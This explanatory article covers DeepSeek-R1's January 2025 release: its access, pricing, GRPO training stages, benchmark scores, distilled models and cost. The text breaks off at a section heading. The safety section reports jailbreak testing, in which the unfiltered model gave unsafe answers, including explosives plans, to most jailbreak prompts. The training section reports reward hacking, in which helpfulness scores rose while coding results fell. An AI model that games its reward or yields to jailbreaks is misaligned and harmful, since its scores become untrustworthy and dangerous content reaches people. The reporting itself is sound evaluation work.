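# DeepSeek-R1's January 2025 release: open weights, visible reasoning and a consumer app

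## What was already public before 20 January 2025

DeepSeek, a company in Hangzhou, China, released the AI language model DeepSeek-R1 on 20 January 2025. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, also co-founded the hedge fund High-Flyer, which financed the company. From the day of release, anyone could download R1, pay to call it from their own software, or use it for free in DeepSeek's chat app. On 27 January, the app was the top free app in Apple's US App Store, and shares in the chip maker Nvidia fell by about 17 per cent.

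DeepSeek had been publishing models, prices and papers for more than a year before the release, though many people first heard of it that week. The American company OpenAI had started selling a comparable system four months earlier. How abrupt the release was depends on what outsiders could already see, use or download on 19 January.

### Some terms

A language model produces text by repeatedly predicting the next token (a word or a piece of one). Its behaviour depends on numbers called parameters, or weights, which training adjusts to improve the predictions. DeepSeek-V3, which DeepSeek built R1 on, has 671 billion parameters.

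A company can keep a model's weights on its own servers and let people use the model through a chat page or an API, an interface that other companies' software calls and that the company charges for per million tokens. Or it can publish the weights so that anyone can download, run and modify the model, which is then called "open weights". Such a model falls short of open source because the training data stay private, as Mercer, Spillard and Martin (2025) point out in *Brief analysis of DeepSeek R1 and its implications for Generative AI*. At one byte per parameter, DeepSeek-V3 fills about 671 gigabytes and needs a server with several expensive chips, so most people who use a model this large still do so through someone else's website or API.

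A reasoning model is a language model trained to write out a long chain of intermediate steps, called a reasoning trace, before it gives its answer. Much of the training is reinforcement learning (RL), in which the model makes many attempts at a problem, a program scores them, and an update to the weights makes attempts like the successful ones more likely. Mathematics and programming suit this method because a program can check a numerical answer or test code.

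### The releases of 2024

DeepSeek first became known in China for its low prices. In May 2024 it released DeepSeek-V2 with open weights and charged 1 yuan (about 14 US cents) per million tokens of input and 2 yuan per million tokens of output. Within weeks Alibaba, Baidu and ByteDance had cut the prices of their own models.

Part of V2's saving came from its design. While a model generates text, it holds intermediate results for every earlier token in a key-value cache, which takes up much of a chip's memory. In the standard design, with *n* attention heads (parallel units that relate each token to the ones before it) of dimension *d*, every layer stores 2 × *n* × *d* numbers per token. *A Review of DeepSeek Models' Key Innovative Techniques* (Wang and Kantarcioglu, 2025) gives the figure for V2 as 4.5 × *d*, regardless of the number of heads. A smaller cache lets one chip serve more users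 at once. DeepSeek published this design along with the weights eight months before R1, so competitors could already learn much of how the company was able to charge so little.

OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, introduced the first widely used reasoning model on 12 September 2024. OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024) reported that the model, o1, ranked in the 89th percentile on competitive programming questions and would place among the top 500 students in the United States on the AIME, a qualifying exam for the national mathematical olympiad. The company released an early version, o1-preview, the same day. Subscribers to its paid Plus and Team plans got 30 messages a week with o1-preview and 50 with o1-mini, a smaller, cheaper model. Enterprise and university customers got access a week later, and only developers in a high usage tier could call the models through the API.

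OpenAI withheld o1's raw reasoning trace, partly for competitive reasons, and showed users a summary instead. DeepLearning.AI, an online education company, complained in the subtitle of *OpenAI Forges Chains of Thought* that users could not see the reasoning steps. OpenAI also did not publish the model's weights. It disclosed that a large-scale RL algorithm had taught the model to use its chain of thought productively, so other laboratories knew which family of methods had worked, though not the full recipe.

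On 20 November 2024, ten weeks after OpenAI launched o1-preview, DeepSeek released R1-Lite-Preview in its web chat. It claimed that the model performed at o1-preview's level on the AIME and on MATH, a collection of 12,500 problems ranging from high-school to competition difficulty. Users could see the reasoning trace as the model produced it, which The Decoder's *First open source alternative to OpenAI's o1 comes from China* called a key difference from OpenAI's product. The preview was free, with a limit of 50 messages a day according to DeepLearning.AI's *Reasoning Revealed*. That allowed 350 messages a week, compared with 30 for paying ChatGPT customers when o1-preview launched.

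The rest of R1-Lite-Preview stayed closed. DeepSeek promised open models and an API "soon" but set no date. Maginative's *Chinese AI lab DeepSeek challenges OpenAI with new reasoning model* noted that the company had shared no model card (a standard summary of a model's properties and limits), detailed benchmarks or in-depth account of the training. The claim that the model matched o1-preview therefore rested on DeepSeek's own charts and what users could test by hand. One chart showed AIME scores rising steadily as the model's reasoning grew longer, as they did for OpenAI's model. About a week later, Alibaba's Qwen team published the weights of a smaller reasoning model, QwQ-32B-Preview, which let people run a reasoning model with a visible trace on their own machines.

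On 5 December OpenAI took o1 out of preview. Quartz reported that Plus and Team subscribers got the full model immediately, and that OpenAI's staff conceded a main complaint about the preview was that it was "way too slow". The new version answered faster and did better at code, mathematics and writing. OpenAI also launched a more expensive subscription. Jiang's *Chinese AI disrupter DeepSeek claims top spot in US App Store* lists the following month's prices as 200 dollars a month for unlimited use of the o1 models, or at least 20 dollars for a plan with limited use. No plan gave access to the raw trace or the weights.

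### DeepSeek-V3 and the 5.576 million dollars

DeepSeek released V3, a general-purpose model without the long reasoning phase of o1, on 26 December 2024. Mercer and colleagues class it as a direct competitor to GPT-4o, then OpenAI's standard model. Outsiders could use V3 free in the web chat, call it through the API, or download the weights under DeepSeek's own licence. The company also published a long technical report that gave a training cost of 5.576 million dollars, a figure newspapers repeated a month later.

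DeepSeek's figure of 5.576 million dollars is an estimate of what it would cost to rent the chips for V3's final training run. The run took 2.788 million GPU hours (one GPU hour is one chip working for an hour), and DeepSeek assumed a rental price of 2 dollars per hour. The chips were Nvidia H800s, a version of the H100 that Nvidia had modified for the Chinese market to comply with US export controls. Mercer and colleagues put the length of the run at two months, or roughly 1,440 hours, which implies about 1,900 chips. DeepSeek stated in the same report that the figure left out the cost of earlier research and of trial runs on architecture, algorithms and data. It also left out salaries and the purchase of the machines.

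The stated cost drew doubts once it became famous. Alexandr Wang, the founder of the data company Scale AI, said he believed that DeepSeek had 50,000 H100s, while other commentators found the cost plausible. Mercer and colleagues record both views and take neither side. Both could be right, since a company can own 50,000 chips and train one model on 2,000 of them. Wang's estimate is relevant to DeepSeek's total spending but has little bearing on the cost of a single run.

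DeepSeek had also published most of the technical parts of R1 by New Year. V3 is a mixture-of-experts model, which uses only a few of its many sub-networks to process each token, so it needs much less computation to train and run than its size suggests. Google had used the idea for machine translation in 2020, the French company Mistral used it in its Mixtral model, and DeepSeek published a paper on its own variant in January 2024. Mercer and colleagues, who acknowledge the benefit of hindsight, conclude from this that V3's architecture, at least, was not a sudden breakthrough. GRPO, the RL algorithm that DeepSeek later used for R1, also came from a paper its researchers published in 2024.

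### The phone app came first

The DeepSeek app came out before R1, although popular accounts often treat the two as one launch. Sources disagree by a few days about when the app appeared. DealStreetAsia's *Chinese AI startup DeepSeek overtakes ChatGPT on Apple App Store* gives 10 January 2025, citing the app-data firm Sensor Tower, and Jiang gives the same date for the US App Store. TestingCatalog's *DeepSeek launches iOS and Android apps, challenging ChatGPT with free AI tools* puts the launch on 12 January. Pandaily's *AI Assistant DeepSeek Official App Launched* (2025) gives 13 January and adds that only an iPhone version existed. The Google Play history in *DeepSeek*, by the analytics firm Apptopia, shows the Android version starting on 14 January. DeepSeek (2025) announced the app on 15 January, by which time it was in both stores.

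These dates fit together if the iPhone app was released on 10 January, reporters noticed it over the next three days, and DeepSeek waited to announce it until the Android version was ready. In that case, R1 came out ten days after the app's release and five days after its announcement.

In that announcement DeepSeek named V3 as the model behind the app. It also listed a "Deep-Think mode", so the button that later gave access to R1 was there from the start. The model behind that button before 20 January is not certain, but it was most likely R1-Lite-Preview or a successor, because Pandaily described the app's functions as equivalent to those of the website, where R1-Lite-Preview had been available since November.

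DeepSeek switched to R1 on release day. In its press statement, which Geopolitechs' *DeepSeek Launches Next-Generation Model on Par with OpenAI-o1 Official Version* reproduces in English, the company told users to log in to the website or the app and turn on "Deep Thinking" to use the new model. Because the model runs on DeepSeek's servers, the company could change which model the button used without users installing anything. Android users received an update on 21 January, with a note from DeepSeek that DeepThink now ran on R1 and could work together with web search. On 27 January, the day the app reached first place, TechNode found that DeepSeek was still advertising it in the store as a V3 product. A new user that day who never pressed the button would have been using V3, which had been public for a month.

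Since 15 August 2023, China's interim measures have required a company to carry out a security assessment and file its algorithm with the authorities before offering the Chinese public a generative AI service capable of influencing public opinion. DeepSeek gave no filing number or date in its R1 statement, so it is unclear from that statement whether the company filed R1 separately from its earlier chatbot.

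### Capability, access and attention

Whether R1 came suddenly depends on whether one is dating its capability, access to it or attention to it. A capability is something a model can do, and it exists from the day a laboratory has the model, whether or not outsiders know. Access is what outsiders can do with the model, which depends on its price, its usage limits and whether they can read its reasoning trace and download its weights. Attention is how many people have noticed. Together these make up capability exposure, the process by which people outside a laboratory come to know of, use and adapt to what a model can do. In R1's case, the three changed at different times.

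OpenAI had demonstrated the capability 130 days before R1's release, and DeepSeek had released its own preview 61 days before. Two other Chinese companies also released reasoning models that January. The speech-technology company iFlytek launched one on 15 January, and Moonshot AI released Kimi k1.5, which it claimed was on a par with o1, on the same day as R1. DeepSeek had earlier claimed to match o1-preview, and on 20 January it claimed to have caught up with the full o1, which OpenAI had released only 46 days before.

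Access changed far more. On 19 January, anyone who wanted a model as good as o1 had to pay OpenAI, could not read its reasoning and could not own a copy. DeepSeek lifted all three restrictions the next day. It had already lifted some of them for weaker models when it offered a free preview with visible reasoning in November and released V3's weights in December.

By 27 January, when widespread attention came, the stated cost of V3 had been public for 32 days and the app for 17. If that week's reaction was mostly a late response to things people could have found in December, it is evidence about how news of AI travels, and a more gradual release might have changed little. If people were responding to the new access, the reaction bears directly on iterative deployment, the policy of releasing successive models early and in steps so that developers and society can adapt between them. The question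 is whether people were suddenly exposed to something on 20 January 2025 and, if so, whether it was a capability, the means to use it, or the news that it existed.

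## What DeepSeek released on 20 January and how R1 was trained

On 20 January DeepSeek published the weights of eight models under a licence that let anyone use them commercially, along with a paper on how it had trained them. R1 is the model behind the API and the DeepThink mode of the website and app. R1-Zero is an earlier experiment in which DeepSeek worked out the training method. The other six are much smaller models that DeepSeek trained to imitate R1.

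DeepSeek published two accounts of the training. Guo, Yang, Zhang and colleagues' *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) came out with the weights. In September 2025 *Nature* published a peer-reviewed version by the same team, *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* (2025), with a long supplement on data, cost and safety. Science News' *A look under the hood of DeepSeek's AI models* described it as rare for an AI company to open its models to outside scientists in this way. Several facts disputed in January, including the cost of training R1, became public only with the supplement.

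### The package and its terms

DeepSeek trained both R1 and R1-Zero from V3-Base, the version of V3 before it was trained as a chat assistant. The model card lists 671 billion parameters for each, with 37 billion active for any one token, and a context length of 128,000 tokens (the amount of text the model can consider at once). The sample command in the supplement runs R1 on 16 Nvidia H800 chips in two servers. The six smaller models have between 1.5 and 70 billion parameters, and the smallest fits on an ordinary laptop.

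DeepSeek released the code and weights under the MIT licence, which allows people to use, change and sell them. V3 had come out a month earlier under the company's own licence. DeepSeek also changed its API terms to let customers use the outputs for fine-tuning and distillation. A competitor was now allowed to pay for R1's solutions to a large set of problems and train its own model on them. The small models carry some extra conditions because DeepSeek built them on other companies' weights. AlphaNeural's copy of the model card lists Apache 2.0, another permissive licence, for the four based on Alibaba's Qwen models, and Meta's own licence for the one based on Llama 3.1.

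The API cost 0.55 dollars per million input tokens and 2.19 dollars per million output tokens. Input still cached on DeepSeek's servers from an earlier request cost 0.14 dollars per million. The output price matters most for a reasoning model, because its reasoning is usually far longer than the question or the answer. DeepSeek tested R1 on 366 problems from 2024 mathematics contests, and it wrote an average of 8,793 reasoning tokens per problem. At the output price, that comes to about 1.9 cents per problem, and about 4 cents for the hardest ones, on which R1 wrote more than 18,000 tokens.

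DeepSeek made its API compatible with OpenAI's, so developers whose software already called OpenAI's models had little code to change. They could select R1 by setting the model name to "deepseek-reasoner".

The release was open weights, although DeepSeek called it "fully open-source". According to the paper's supplement, DeepSeek released the weights, the code for running the models, usage guidelines and a sample of the training data. It did not release the rest of the data, the reward models or the software that ran the reinforcement learning. Anyone could run or modify R1, but repeating the training meant rebuilding the data and software from the paper's description.

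### R1-Zero and its rule-based rewards

Companies usually turn a base model into an assistant in two stages. They first use supervised fine-tuning, which adjusts the model's weights so that it reproduces good answers to example questions, and then apply RL. For R1-Zero, DeepSeek skipped the supervised stage and applied RL directly to V3-Base. It argued that people who write example solutions tend to omit the checking and backtracking that led to them, so a model that imitates those solutions may explore less.

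DeepSeek placed each question in a short template with instructions to write the reasoning between one pair of markers and the answer between another, but no advice on how to reason. A program then scored the output on accuracy and format. For a mathematics problem, the model had to put its final result in a box, and the program compared that result with the reference answer. In Science News's summary, a correct answer earned 1 and an incorrect one 0. For a programming problem, the program ran the model's code against test cases. The format reward encouraged the model to keep its reasoning inside the markers.

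DeepSeek scored answers with fixed rules rather than a second neural network to avoid reward hacking, in which a model learns to produce answers that score well without being good. The rules limited which problems it could use. According to the supplement, the RL data contained 26,000 mathematics questions, 17,000 programming-contest questions, 8,000 bug-fixing tasks, 22,000 multiple-choice science questions and 15,000 logic problems. DeepSeek excluded mathematical proofs because a program cannot easily tell whether a proof is correct.

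### How GRPO turns scores into updates

A score of 1 should change the model's weights only a little if the question was easy, but a lot if the model nearly always gets that question wrong. To account for this, GRPO, the algorithm DeepSeek had published in 2024, has the model answer each question several times and compares the answers with one another.

Suppose that the model answers a question *q* with a group of *G* answers, which earn rewards *r*₁ to *r*_G. The "advantage" of answer *i* measures how much better it did than the group:

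*A*ᵢ = (*r*ᵢ − mean of the group's rewards) / (standard deviation of the group's rewards)

If a group of 16 answers has 4 correct ones, the rewards are four 1s and twelve 0s, so the mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is √(0.25 × 0.75) ≈ 0.433. A correct answer gets an advantage of (1 − 0.25) / 0.433 ≈ +1.73, and a wrong one gets (0 − 0.25) / 0.433 ≈ −0.58. The 16 advantages add up to zero. If only one answer is correct, it gets about +3.87 and each of the others about −0.26, so a rare correct answer has a larger effect on the weights. If all 16 are correct, or all are wrong, every reward equals the mean and the model learns nothing from the group.

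Training then adjusts the weights, written θ, to make the following quantity as large as possible, on average over all questions:

*J*(θ) = (1/*G*) × Σᵢ [ min( *ρ*ᵢ*A*ᵢ , clip(*ρ*ᵢ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) × *A*ᵢ ) − β × *D* ]

Here *ρ*ᵢ is the probability that the model with its new weights would write answer *i*, divided by the probability under the old weights, which produced the answer. Raising *ρ*ᵢ for answers with a positive advantage, and lowering it for the others, increases *J*. To keep one lucky answer from changing the model drastically, the clip function holds *ρ*ᵢ between 1 − ε and 1 + ε, where ε is a small number the researchers choose.

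With ε at 0.2, a common textbook value, a correct answer from the example contributes 1.2 × 1.73 ≈ 2.08 once it has become 1.2 times as likely. It contributes the same amount at 1.5 times as likely, so the training gains nothing by raising its probability further. Lowering a wrong answer's probability stops adding to the gain once it has fallen by a fifth. But if the update makes the wrong answer 1.5 times as likely, the minimum is the unclipped value, 1.5 × −0.58 ≈ −0.87, and the full penalty applies. DeepSeek used a looser limit. It credits one of its researchers, Zhibin Gou, with a "large" clipping strategy that improved the results.

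The last term, *D*, estimates the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far the model's probabilities have moved from those of a reference model. If *x* is the reference model's probability for an answer divided by the current model's, the estimate is *x* − log *x* − 1. It is zero when the two probabilities are equal and positive otherwise, and β sets its weight. The model must be able to change a lot over thousands of steps, so DeepSeek periodically replaced the reference with the latest version of the model. The supplement gives the settings for a run on Alibaba's Qwen2.5-32B, in which β was 0.001 and DeepSeek replaced the reference every 400 steps. Each step used 32 questions with 16 answers each, or 512 answers.

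The older and more common algorithm, PPO (Proximal Policy Optimization), calculates advantages using a second "value" model, which predicts the final reward from a partly written answer. The value model is usually about as large as the model being trained, so it uses a lot of memory. Predicting the reward is also hard for long reasoning, because the model being trained may later retract what it wrote earlier. PPO also normally penalizes divergence token by token, which can discourage long answers.

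DeepSeek compared PPO and GRPO on the MATH problems with a 16-billion-parameter model. PPO did considerably worse with the default setting in most open-source software but came close to GRPO after careful tuning. This is evidence that GRPO takes less compute and is easier to use, but it gives little reason to think that R1 owed its ability to GRPO in particular.

### What R1-Zero learned

R1-Zero solved 15.6 per cent of the problems in AIME 2024, the olympiad qualifying exam, at the start of training and more than 70 per cent by the end. Its accuracy on the hardest of the five levels of the MATH benchmark rose from about 55 to about 90 per cent. Its answers grew from hundreds of tokens to thousands, though DeepSeek had not rewarded length. The model began to go back over earlier steps and try other approaches. The January paper reproduces a solution, labelled an "aha moment", in which the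 model interrupts itself to reconsider.

DeepSeek also counted words such as "wait", "however" and "mistake" in the model's output, using a list that three people had drawn up. The total rose five- to sevenfold during training. "Wait" hardly appeared at first, appeared occasionally between steps 4,000 and 7,000, and became frequent after step 8,000. Some of the overall rise must come from the answers getting longer, but the late appearance of "wait" is harder to explain that way.

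DeepSeek presents these habits as something the model found for itself, but V3-Base's pre-training text included a great deal of mathematics and code, and some web pages containing answers written by OpenAI's models. To test whether earlier exposure to reasoning models explained the result, DeepSeek ran the same kind of training on Qwen2-Math-7B, which Alibaba had released in August 2024, a month before o1. After about 10,000 steps it solved 22.3 per cent of AIME 2024, against 7.9 per cent for the ordinary assistant version of the model. So RL can produce a large gain without any traces from o1 in the base model, although 22 per cent is far below R1-Zero's score. *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper* (Gibney, 2025) quotes an outside researcher as saying that the evidence for very high performance from pure RL was by then "fairly clear".

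Model size made a large difference. DeepSeek reports that its first attempts, with models of 7 and 16 billion parameters, brought no meaningful improvement on the AIME, and that these models began to repeat themselves as their answers got longer. Models of 32, 230 and 671 billion parameters did improve. GRPO may be part of the reason, since a model gets no training signal from a problem it never solves, and a stronger base model will solve more problems by chance. DeepSeek also listed two methods that had not worked for it: rewarding individual steps of the reasoning, and the tree search that Google DeepMind's AlphaGo had used for Go. Both were popular guesses about how to build a model like o1, so the list could save other laboratories some time.

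### The four stages from R1-Zero to R1

R1-Zero mixed languages within one answer, wrote reasoning that was hard to read, and followed instructions badly. On IF-Eval, which tests whether a model keeps to explicit requirements such as a word limit, it scored 46.6 per cent, against 86.1 for V3. DeepSeek therefore went back to V3-Base and trained a second model in four stages.

In the cold start, DeepSeek trained the new model on readable examples before any RL. It collected thousands of questions, had R1-Zero solve each one several times, and kept the solutions that were correct and legible. Human annotators rewrote some of the traces in a conversational style, then a language model rewrote more in the same style and people checked the results. DeepSeek says it chose this style mainly for the product, because users find a trace more engaging when it reads like someone thinking in the first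 person. R1-Zero had tended to write "we" or avoid pronouns, while R1 more often writes "I". DeepSeek warns in the supplement that this may lead users to trust the model more than they should. It attributes the vivid style to its own engineering and says the style is not a sign of human-like intelligence.

DeepSeek then trained the model with reasoning RL, again using GRPO and rule-based rewards, and added a reward for staying in one language. In tests on a smaller model, the mixing of languages got steadily worse without this reward, while adding it kept the language consistent but slightly lowered scores on code.

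In the third stage, DeepSeek used rejection sampling. It had the model from the reasoning RL stage answer each question several times, then discarded wrong answers and traces that mixed languages or contained long, unreadable paragraphs. For questions that a fixed rule could not mark, V3 compared the answer with the reference. DeepSeek then added general material such as writing, translation and factual questions, much of it from V3's training. The full set had 804,745 examples, of which 395,285 were mathematics, 211,129 code and 177,812 general, with about 10,000 each for science and logic. The examples averaged 5,355 tokens, for a total of about 4.3 billion. DeepSeek then started again from V3-Base and trained it on this set.

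The last stage was RL on all kinds of requests. Rules still scored the reasoning problems. For 66,000 general questions and another 12,000 about harmful requests, DeepSeek used two neural reward models, which it had trained on rankings of answers for helpfulness and harmlessness. At this stage it ran into reward hacking, which it had avoided with R1-Zero. In one run, the helpfulness score kept rising while the model's results on programming contests fell. For tasks without a reliable score, DeepSeek stopped the RL after hundreds of steps, compared with about 10,000 for R1-Zero.

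The revised version of the paper gives scores after every training stage. The last row, AlpacaEval 2.0, shows the percentage of open-ended requests on which a judge model prefers the tested model's answer to a baseline answer.

| Test | R1-Zero | After cold start | After reasoning RL | After supervised training | Final R1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 (%) | 77.9 | 59.0 | 74.0 | 78.1 | 79.8 |
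| GPQA Diamond (%) | 75.8 | 66.1 | 70.7 | 71.2 | 71.5 |
| Codeforces rating | 1444 | 1534 | 1687 | 1746 | 2029 |
| IF-Eval (%) | 46.6 | 71.7 | 72.0 | 78.1 | 83.3 |
| AlpacaEval 2.0 (%) | 24.7 | 50.1 | 55.8 | 62.1 | 87.6 |

The cold start lowered the model's AIME score by 19 points, and recovering them took two further stages. The final R1 scored only 2 points higher than R1-Zero on that exam, and 4 points lower on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level questions in physics, chemistry and biology. Three of the four stages improved usefulness more than reasoning in mathematics and science. Programming was the exception, as the model's rating on Codeforces, a contest website with chess-style ratings, rose at every stage.

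### The scores against o1

DeepSeek claimed that R1 performed on a par with the version of OpenAI's o1 dated 17 December 2024. The comparison below covers three of the most quoted tests, including MATH-500, a selection of 500 problems from MATH.

| Test | R1-Zero, January paper | R1-Zero, *Nature* version | R1 | o1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 71.0% | 77.9% | 79.8% | 79.2% |
| MATH-500 | 95.9% | 95.9% | 97.3% | 96.4% |
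| GPQA Diamond | 73.3% | 75.8% | 71.5% | 75.7% |

*DeepSeek-R1* gave R1-Zero's AIME score as 71.0 per cent when it was first published in January, but the peer-reviewed version gives 77.9 per cent. R1-Zero's GPQA score also rose, while its scores on MATH-500 and two programming tests stayed the same. This suggests that DeepSeek retested the same model on AIME and GPQA rather than training a new one. R1's scores are identical in both versions.

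R1 leads o1 on the AIME by less than one question. On GPQA, o1 leads by 4 points, and people with doctorate-level training and web access scored 81.2 per cent. The two models have nearly the same Codeforces rating (2029 for R1 and 2061 for o1). However, o1 did clearly better on Aider-Polyglot, which tests code editing in several languages (61.7 to 53.3 per cent), and on SimpleQA, which asks for obscure facts (47.0 to 30.1 per cent). "On a par" is fair for contest mathematics and contest programming and somewhat generous elsewhere. DeepSeek lists software engineering, tool use and sensitivity to prompt wording among R1's weaknesses.

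The comparison with o1 calls for some caution. DeepSeek took o1's results from OpenAI's reports because it found the o1 API difficult to reach from mainland China, so each company ran its own model under its own conditions. The AIME 2024 problems had also been on the web for months when the company gathered V3's training text. DeepSeek removed texts that shared ten consecutive words or word pieces with a test question, about six million of them for mathematics alone, but concedes that this method misses paraphrases.

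AIME 2025 avoids the second problem because it took place after DeepSeek had trained R1. R1 solved an average of 11.3 of the 15 questions, compared with 12.0 for o1, 6.2 for the average human participant and 3.3 for V3. R1 therefore kept most of its advantage over ordinary models on an exam it could not have seen.

R1 also did well in some evaluations outside the company. On 24 January it shared first place with o1 and a Google model on Chatbot Arena, a website where users vote for the better of two anonymous answers, after scores were adjusted for the length and formatting of answers. Gibney reports that academic researchers who tried R1 on ScienceAgentBench, a set of data-analysis tasks, found that it was not the most accurate model but was among the best for its cost.

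### The six smaller models

The six distilled models carry R1's name, but DeepSeek made them by further training existing open-weight models, four Qwen models from Alibaba and two Llama models from Meta. It trained them for two or three passes over the 800,000 examples from R1's third stage, without RL. The results follow, with two OpenAI models for comparison.

| Model | AIME 2024 | GPQA Diamond | LiveCodeBench (programming) |
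|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 28.9% | 33.8% | 16.9% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 55.5% | 49.1% | 37.6% |
| R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 50.4% | 49.0% | 39.6% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | 69.7% | 59.1% | 53.1% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 72.6% | 62.1% | 57.2% |
| R1-Distill-Llama-70B | 70.0% | 65.2% | 57.5% |
| OpenAI o1-mini | 63.6% | 60.0% | 53.8% |
| OpenAI GPT-4o | 9.3% | 49.9% | 32.9% |

DeepSeek's announcement described the 32B and 70B models as on a par with OpenAI's o1-mini. They beat it on all three tests in the table but trail it on Codeforces, where o1-mini is rated 1820 and they are rated 1691 and 1633 respectively. The company also promoted its smallest model as better than GPT-4o at mathematics. The small model does beat GPT-4o on the AIME and MATH-500, but GPT-4o is far better at the science questions. In programming, GPT-4o is well ahead on LiveCodeBench but behind on Codeforces,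 where it is rated 759 and the small model 954.

DeepSeek then tested whether a small model could do as well with RL alone. It trained Qwen2.5-32B for more than 10,000 steps with the method it had used for R1-Zero, and the model reached 47.0 per cent on AIME 2024, about the level of Alibaba's QwQ-32B-Preview. The distilled version of the same base model reached 72.6 per cent. At this size, distillation from a strong reasoning model took less compute and produced better results than RL alone.

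That result is as important as R1's own scores for anyone tracking how fast a capability spreads. Once a strong model's reasoning traces are available and its owner allows others to train on them, a laboratory with modest resources can transfer much of the model's ability to one that runs on one or two chips. On the same day, DeepSeek released R1, gave permission to train other models on its outputs, and published six smaller models trained this way.

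### What the 294,000 dollars covers

DeepSeek gave no training cost for R1 in January. News reports that week cited 5.576 million dollars, which was the cost of V3's final training run. The *Nature* supplement later gave R1's training cost as 294,000 dollars, with enough detail to recalculate it.

The R1-Zero run used 512 H800 chips (64 × 8) for about 198 hours, or 101,376 GPU hours. Training R1 took the same chips about 80 hours, or 40,960 GPU hours, and creating the data for supervised training took another 5,000 GPU hours. At $2 per GPU hour, the rental price DeepSeek had also assumed for V3, the total of about 147,000 GPU hours comes to $294,000: $202,000 for R1-Zero, $82,000 for R1 and $10,000 for the data. Some reports give the number of chips as 648, most likely because the multiplication sign dropped out of "64*8". That number can't be right, because the R1-Zero run would then have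 used about 128,000 GPU hours instead of 101,376.

The sum covers only work done after V3-Base was trained. Anyone without such a base model would have to add V3's cost, for a total of about 5.87 million dollars, of which R1's part is 5 per cent. The figure also leaves out the preparatory experiments, which DeepSeek ran on Nvidia A100 chips with a 30-billion-parameter model. The table has no entry for the failed attempts with small models, step rewards and tree search, for training the six distilled models, or for the annotators, researchers and machines. A week after the release, stock market investors were arguing about how well such figures represent the cost of building a frontier model.

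The narrow figure was still informative for other laboratories. Anyone could download V3-Base for free, so a university consortium with a working recipe could have afforded the extra computation needed to bring it near o1's level. The consortium would also have had to assemble the data and write the software, which the computing bill did not include.

### Safety tests, in January and in September

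In January DeepSeek published hardly anything about safety. Its paper mentions the harmlessness reward in the last stage of training and reports that R1 scored lower on a Chinese test of factual knowledge after "safety RL" because it refused to answer some questions. The paper contains no safety evaluation, although DeepSeek could not recall the weights once it had released them.

The peer-reviewed version of the paper, published in September 2025, contains a safety report with results from six public benchmarks, DeepSeek's own test questions, tests in fifty languages and attempts to bypass the model's refusals. DeepSeek took some of the scores from a public leaderboard in April 2025, and the comparison includes Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025. At least part of this testing therefore took place after R1's release. It is unknown whether DeepSeek ran comparable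 tests before 20 January without publishing them.

According to the report, DeepSeek runs what it calls a risk control system on its own R1 service. The system checks each exchange against a list of keywords and sends any suspicious exchange to V3, with a prompt containing eleven safety rules. If V3 finds a breach, the system can retract the answer. The downloadable weights don't include this system, and DeepSeek advises developers who run R1 themselves to build something similar.

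DeepSeek tested R1 on 1,120 questions of its own, half in Chinese and half in English, and judged 25.2 per cent of the answers unsafe when the model ran without its risk control system. With the system on, the unsafe share fell to 8.5 per cent, while the share of outright refusals rose from 5.6 to 27.3 per cent. The unsafe share was 9.0 per cent for o1, 10.7 per cent for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 22.0 per cent for GPT-4o. DeepSeek writes that R1 handles questions about illegal behaviour "exceptionally well". On those questions, 6.6 per cent of R1's answers were unsafe with the risk control system and 28.9 per cent without it, the highest share of any model in the comparison.

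Of the six public benchmarks, HarmBench, a collection of harmful requests, showed the widest gap between R1 with the filter, which scored 89.3 out of 100, and R1 without it, which scored 35.0. DeepSeek attributes the low score to questions on intellectual property, such as requests for song lyrics. When DeepSeek left the reasoning trace out of the assessment, the score without the filter rose to 58.0, so in many cases the trace contained material that the final answer did not.

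DeepSeek then combined its questions with 2,232 jailbreak templates, which are prompts designed to make a model ignore its safety training. Without the risk control system, R1 gave unsafe answers 85.9 per cent of the time, compared with 36.4 per cent for V3 (which shares R1's base model), 30.4 per cent for GPT-4o and 12.1 per cent for o1. With the system, R1's rate fell to 4.3 per cent, mostly because the system blocked 87.3 per cent of the exchanges.

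The figures for the American models include whatever filters their makers run, so comparing them with the bare R1 is partly comparing a finished product with a model that has no filters. The comparison is still the right one for judging a release of weights, because people who download R1 get the bare model. The revised *DeepSeek-R1* calls the model's inherent safety moderate and comparable to GPT-4o's. That fits the results on plain questions and the average over fifty languages (74.2 for the bare R1 and 75.2 for GPT-4o), but not the jailbreak results. The same statement acknowledges that a jailbroken R1 can produce plans for making explosives, that better reasoning makes such plans more workable, and that further fine-tuning can strip out a public model's protections.

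These tests measure how often the model produces content it should refuse, but not how much more R1 would help an attacker than a search engine or an older model would.

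## The visible reasoning traces and what others did with them

When a user turned on "Deep Thinking", R1 showed its whole reasoning trace before it gave an answer. OpenAI showed o1's users only a summary. Because R1's full traces were visible, anyone could collect them and train a smaller model on them. Researchers soon began studying the traces to learn how such models reach their answers. A year later, American and Chinese companies were still arguing about who had trained on whose outputs.

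### What users and developers saw

A trace from R1 reads like someone thinking aloud. *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology* (Marjanović, Patel et al., 2025) reproduces one for a primary-school problem that asks how many bolts of fibre a robe takes if it needs 2 blue bolts and half that much white. The trace begins with a statement that R1 is "not super confident with these kinds of problems". It soon reaches 2 + 1 = 3, then checks three times whether "half that much" could mean something else. R1 then closes the trace and writes a tidy solution in three steps.

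Developers got the same text through the API. Each reply had separate fields for the trace and the answer, and software that received the reply piece by piece got the trace first. In a longer conversation, R1's input did not include its earlier traces, and the API returned an error if a developer sent one back. In its documentation, DeepSeek told developers they could "view, display, and distill" the trace. OpenAI's API customers paid for o1's reasoning tokens but could not read them, which the programmer Simon Willison called frustrating in *Notes on OpenAI’s new o1 chain-of-thought models*.

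DeepSeek could not have hidden the trace from everyone, because R1 writes its reasoning as ordinary text and anyone who runs the downloaded weights can read it on their own machine.

### Why OpenAI hid o1's reasoning

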